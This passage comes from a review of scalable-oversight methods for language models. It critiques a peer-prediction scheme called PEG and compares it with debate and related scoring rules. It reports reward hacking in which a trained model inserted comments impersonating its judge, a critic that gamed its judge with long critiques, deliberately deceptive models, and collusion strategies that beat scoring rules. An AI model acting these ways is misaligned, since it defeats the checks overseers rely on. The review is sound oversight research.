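In one case, all three discriminators first rejected the generator's correct answer about a living and a nonliving thing (a tree removing a gas from the air), then later accepted it. None could have copied the new verdict from a peer, since all three had started with the opposite one. They may already have been close to the borderline, or the updates may have made them more likely to say "correct" in general. Eight questions chosen as an illustration aren't enough to show which explanation is right, or how often reversals like the Europa one happen. On the full test, corrections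 clearly outnumber new mistakes.

### Accuracy without a test of honesty

The discriminators in these experiments had no incentive to misreport. The prompt describes the model as "an expert evaluator", and nothing rewards it for accepting a bad answer or penalizes it for rejecting one. So, as far as anyone can tell, each discriminator's first verdict was already truthful.

That makes the gains hard to use as evidence for the truthfulness theorems. DeepSeek-Qwen's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 29 points, so it must have changed its answer on at least 29% of the questions. If it was honest both before and after, honesty can't explain the rise. An appendix illustration again treats being wrong as being dishonest when it describes some discriminators as giving "untruthful reports" that the rewards then bring into line with the ground truth.

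The PEG experiments show that the updates can make sincere but mistaken discriminators more accurate. This is useful, but it doesn't test honesty. A test of honesty would give one discriminator a motive to misreport, such as a side reward for approving certain false answers, and then check whether the game's rewards outweighed it. Qiu and colleagues use peer prediction to address deceptive answers.

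### How far the numbers can be trusted

The GPQA results add almost nothing to the case for PEG. The final vote gets 101 of the 448 questions right, while guessing among four options would get 112, give or take about 9. The plain vote before the updates gets only 41, far too few to explain by chance. Part of the cause may be that there is no majority when three voters pick three different options. If such splits count as wrong, three voters guessing at random would score only 15.6%, and making them agree more often would raise the score even if they learned nothing. The figures are consistent with this, since the vote improves by 13 points on GPQA while the discriminators improve by an average of 6.

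The comparisons with larger models also overstate PEG's benefit. Chen and colleagues compare its ARC-Challenge score with 56.0% for LLaMA-65B and 53.0% for PaLM-540B, and its MMLU score with 43.9% for GPT-3 given five worked examples. Those models are considerably older than Qwen2.5, which beats LLaMA-65B by about 27 points on ARC-Challenge without PEG. PEG adds 4 more points, so most of the lead comes from progress in training small models.

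Chen and colleagues also varied the batch size from 4 to 15 questions. As batches grew, accuracy held steady on ARC-Easy and fell slightly on the other three tests. They suggest that larger batches contain more varied questions, so the assumption that the questions in a batch are alike would hold less well. Another possible cause is that the updates overshot. The determinants grow with the number of questions, so for the same relationship between two discriminators, the expected payment is 588 times larger with 15 questions than with 4. If the step size stayed at its default of 0.1, each update would have been roughly a hundred times stronger. Rescaling the payments would separate the two causes.

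The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. This matters most on ARC-Easy, where PEG leads Qwen alone by only 1.35 points. The ARC-Challenge percentages are consistent with a test of 1,170 questions, so PEG's lead there is 48 questions, which is probably too many to be luck. The paper also doesn't report the generator's separate accuracy after its updates, although the method's stated goal is to improve the generator's answers.

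The experiments also lack the comparisons that would show whether the determinant rule is responsible for the gains. One comparison would keep the discriminators and the updates but reward plain agreement between discriminators. (The consensus-game baseline instead rewards agreement with the generator.) Another would average the three discriminators' probabilities, with no game. If averaging scored about 87% on ARC-Challenge, reaching that accuracy would not require the determinant rule.

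Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. It tested the older rule, which asks each participant to predict the others' answers. Four language models judged 871 code-review items, and every version of the rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. A check on 150 questions, some from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, showed the same pattern. Liu attributes this to the models' shared training data and the fact that they aren't strategic agents. The rule did reduce calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21 to 32 percent. The accuracy finding doesn't carry over directly to PEG, which did far better than its own plain vote, because Liu used the rule in place of a vote, while PEG changes the verdicts before the vote. But it shows that a rule designed to make people honest doesn't necessarily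 make a panel of models more accurate.

The baselines also don't include debate between models, though Chen and colleagues cite its success as part of their motivation for using several discriminators.

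## How the method compares with debate and other oversight schemes

PEG is one of many proposals for scalable oversight, the task of supervising AI systems on problems that the supervisor can't check unaided. The best known is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If so, the debater with the true answer should usually win, even if the judge couldn't have found that answer alone.

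In PEG, each discriminator returns a single letter and a formula computes the scores, with no arguments and no separate judge. No discriminator can earn more by being eloquent, but a supervisor also has no reasoning to inspect. In the earlier Europa example, a supervisor would see three votes for a false explanation of the moon's cracked ice and no reason to doubt it. An opposing debater could have mentioned the pull of Jupiter's gravity, which a non-expert can look up.

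### When debate helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model both proposed a solution and acted as its critic, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model argued for its solution and no critic replied.

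Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score is macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the critic–judge pairs that didn't benefit, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed transcripts without a critic, but in 16–31% with one. Further rounds of rebuttal did not improve the results. The critics were allowed to agree with the solution, so the experiment is closer to getting a second opinion than to a contest in which one side must defend a falsehood.

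Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did assign opposing sides in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when participants instead read one model's case for an assigned answer and could ask it questions (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

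The human result is encouraging but modest. The percentages match a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after, a statistically significant improvement. However, guessing would give 46 right answers, give or take about 5, so the final score isn't clearly better than chance. The starting score was low partly by design, since about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

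Model judges did worse. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Another small judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which PEG uses as its generator and as one of its discriminators. When Carro and colleagues gave the small models background beliefs before the debate, Qwen was the only one whose accuracy fell significantly. Models of the size PEG uses may therefore be poor at weighing arguments, which is a point in favour of PEG because it doesn't rely on that ability.

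A more cooperative format can help weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two expert models start with different answers, look for the source of their disagreement, and may change their answers. Weak judges reached 62.1% accuracy this way, compared with 49.2% after standard debate, which is about chance because the study focuses on cases where one of the two answers is right. But Jiang, Chen and colleagues assume that the experts reason honestly, while debate was meant to handle dishonest experts. Their format also shares PEG's risk that the models will agree on a wrong answer, which the judge will almost always accept.

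### What happens under training

In all these experiments, the debaters' behaviour was fixed. A model trained on a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions.

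When training also included a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without a critic, it peaked at 72.6%, and training on the real answers reached 77.3%. However, the critic learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it won almost every exchange by writing very long critiques, until Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words.

This matters for PEG because, when its generator is told to answer correctly, it earns a reward if most of the discriminators accept the answer. This resembles the setup without a critic, but with three judges instead of one. The determinant rule rewards the discriminators for being informative about one another, but it gives none of them a reason to expose a wrong answer that fools all three. Multiple-choice questions leave the generator little room for persuasion, and Chen and colleagues stopped training after ten updates. A generator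 that writes free text and trains for longer could have many more chances to exploit the discriminators.

### Models that revise one another's answers

"Debate" also refers to a different method, usually called multi-agent debate, and this is the one Chen and colleagues cite as motivation. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the final answer. The copies don't have to defend assigned sides or convince a weaker judge. On grade-school mathematics, three copies reached 85% accuracy after two rounds, compared with 81% for a majority vote without discussion and 77% for a single copy.

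Later tests of debate were less favourable. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared five debate methods with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks one model to reason step by step. Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, no debate method beat chain-of-thought more than 20% of the time. Sampling several chains of thought from one model and taking a vote usually did better still. On ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini, for example, this vote scored 93.9%, chain-of-thought 93.5%, and Du and colleagues' debate method 90.8%.

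None of PEG's baselines includes step-by-step reasoning or repeated sampling, the methods that multi-agent debate mostly failed to outperform. PEG does already mix different models, the one change that helped every method Zhang and colleagues tried.

Mixing models also seems to limit conformity. When three copies of one model discussed a debate they had judged, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority switched sides 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. Minority judges who were right gave up their answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs 18% of the time. In seven-judge panels drawn from several models, the pattern reversed, with 11% giving up a right answer and 28% correcting a wrong one. PEG's updates also pull its discriminators towards a shared verdict, but the discriminators don't exchange reasons, and two of the three have closely related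 base models.

### Scoring an answer by what it helps to predict

The closest alternative to PEG is the method of Qiu and colleagues, which also uses peer prediction but scores free-text answers instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Several participant models answer a question. A separate "expert" model, which may be very small, then estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first given only the question and then given another participant's answer as well. The other participant's score is the difference between the two estimates.

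If $A_s$ is the answer under evaluation, $A_t$ is the answer to predict, and $\Pr_j$ is the probability that expert $j$ assigns, the score is

$$S_s = \sum_{t}\sum_{j}\left[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\right].$$

If the expert gives the other answer a probability of 0.2 from the question alone and 0.5 after reading $A_s$, the participant earns log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If $A_s$ is misleading and lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the participant loses about 0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often anticipate other people's answers, including their mistakes, and that helping anyone predict an informed answer requires this understanding.

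The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the one Kong proved for PEG's payment rule. Honesty is an equilibrium here, but not a dominant strategy. The first theorem also requires all participants and experts to share the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem drops this requirement if the pool of models is large and varied enough. With $m$ experts and $n$ participants, the smaller of the two numbers must satisfy

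$$\min(m, n)\ \ge\ \frac{16B}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{B}{\epsilon}+\frac{N}{\delta}\right).$$

$B$ is the sum of two limits, one on how much a single answer can reveal about another and one on how far the models' beliefs differ. $N$ is the number of possible answers, $\epsilon$ is the most a model could gain by lying, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $N=4$, $B=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires 720 participants and 720 experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem can't explain the experiment's success.

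The best evidence that peer prediction can counter deception is an experiment by Qiu and colleagues. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used to compute the scores had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well. PEG's experiments did not include a comparable test.

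Qiu and colleagues separately tested how well scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. They suggest that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and relies heavily on the answer it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one hurts it a lot.

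The drawback is that stronger experts can make the scores worse. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the correctness of answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. (Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for a good score.)

| Size of expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
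| Consistency-based score | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Model judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, so although the method runs without ground-truth labels, setting it up safely may require some. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematics topics but −0.56 for general knowledge.

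### Judging sources instead of models

Peer prediction can also filter the material a model reads. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies it to search engines that summarise several web pages, where one misleading page can distort the summary. The system drafts a summary, splits it into claims, and checks whether each page supports or contradicts them. It judges each page only on claims taken from other pages, so that a page's own text doesn't determine which claims it is tested on.

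A page's score is its rate of agreement with other pages on the same claim, minus its rate of agreement when the system compares verdicts on different claims. A page that supports every claim scores zero, because it agrees equally often in both comparisons. Unlike PEG's rule, this rule also penalises a page that reverses every verdict, as long as the other pages are informative on average. The system drops low-scoring pages and rewrites the summary, so the reward is inclusion in the final version.

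This raised the share of correct answers from 38.6% for the best baseline to 72.3% on one set of questions, and from 38.4% to 77.1% on another. But the test conditions were favourable, because honest pages were always in the majority. Jiang, Feng and Mehta generated the pages with a language model, and for each question five pages gave the right answer and two gave a wrong one.

In Liu's test, which had no planted liars, a plain majority vote did slightly better than the Bayesian truth serum. The serum depends on participants' predictions, but Liu notes that a model's stated confidence is generated text and need not reflect any coherent belief. The two results are compatible because peer prediction is much more useful when a few unreliable sources stand out from the rest than when all the participants are sincere and make similar mistakes. PEG's panel is more like Liu's, although its discriminators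 differed widely in accuracy.

### Collusion

Any scheme that scores participants against one another is open to collusion, in which several of them coordinate on a false report. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone. In one of their tests with four participants and a 7B expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a 0.36B expert, the honest models still scored higher against two deceivers, and results were mixed against three.

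PEG's determinant rule protects against the simplest collusion, since discriminators that always give the same verdict earn no reward. Jiang, Feng and Mehta tested this kind of attack on their own rule by adding four sources that contradicted every claim. Their rule gave the four scores near zero, while scoring by majority agreement rewarded them and ranked a malicious source above truthful ones.

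A more careful group of colluders would vary its verdicts. If two sources support every claim that contains a number and reject the rest, and half of the claims contain one, their verdicts always match on the same claim and match half the time on different claims. Their score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for two perfectly accurate sources when half the claims are true. PEG has the same weakness, as the earlier example of judging answers by length showed. The colluders wouldn't need to communicate, because models with similar training could pick up the same cue independently.

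One way to avoid collusion between models is to use only one. In internal coherence maximisation, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025, a single model searches for a set of labels in which each label is predictable from the others and none contradict one another. But a misconception can also be coherent, and a single model has no peer that might disagree with it.

### Where direct comparisons are missing

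None of the studies discussed here tests PEG against debate, multi-agent debate, Qiu and colleagues' scoring or internal coherence. Scores from different papers can't replace a direct comparison, because the tasks, models and measures differ. A fair test would use the same models, questions and amount of computation for every scheme, and include some participants with a reason to lie.

| Scheme | What earns a reward | Who judges | What it assumes | What breaks it |
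|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | Verdicts that are informative about peers' verdicts | Peer models, through a formula | One reporting rule per model; largely separate mistakes | Shared mistakes or irrelevant cues |
| Debate | Convincing the judge | A person or weaker model | Lies are easier to refute than to defend | Persuasive falsehoods; judges that don't check |
| Multi-agent debate | Nothing; models only revise | Usually a majority vote | Models correct more than they mislead | Conformity |
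| Qiu and colleagues' scoring | Helping to predict another answer | A small expert model | Shared beliefs, or a very large pool | Many deceivers; an expert that is too strong |
| Source scoring for summaries | Agreement beyond chance | Other sources, through a formula | Sources are informative on average and err separately | Coordinated, varied falsehoods |
| Bayesian truth serum | Answers more common than predicted | The whole panel | Separate information and meaningful forecasts | Shared training data |
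| Internal coherence | Labels that fit together | The model itself | The truth is the most coherent option | Consistent misconceptions |
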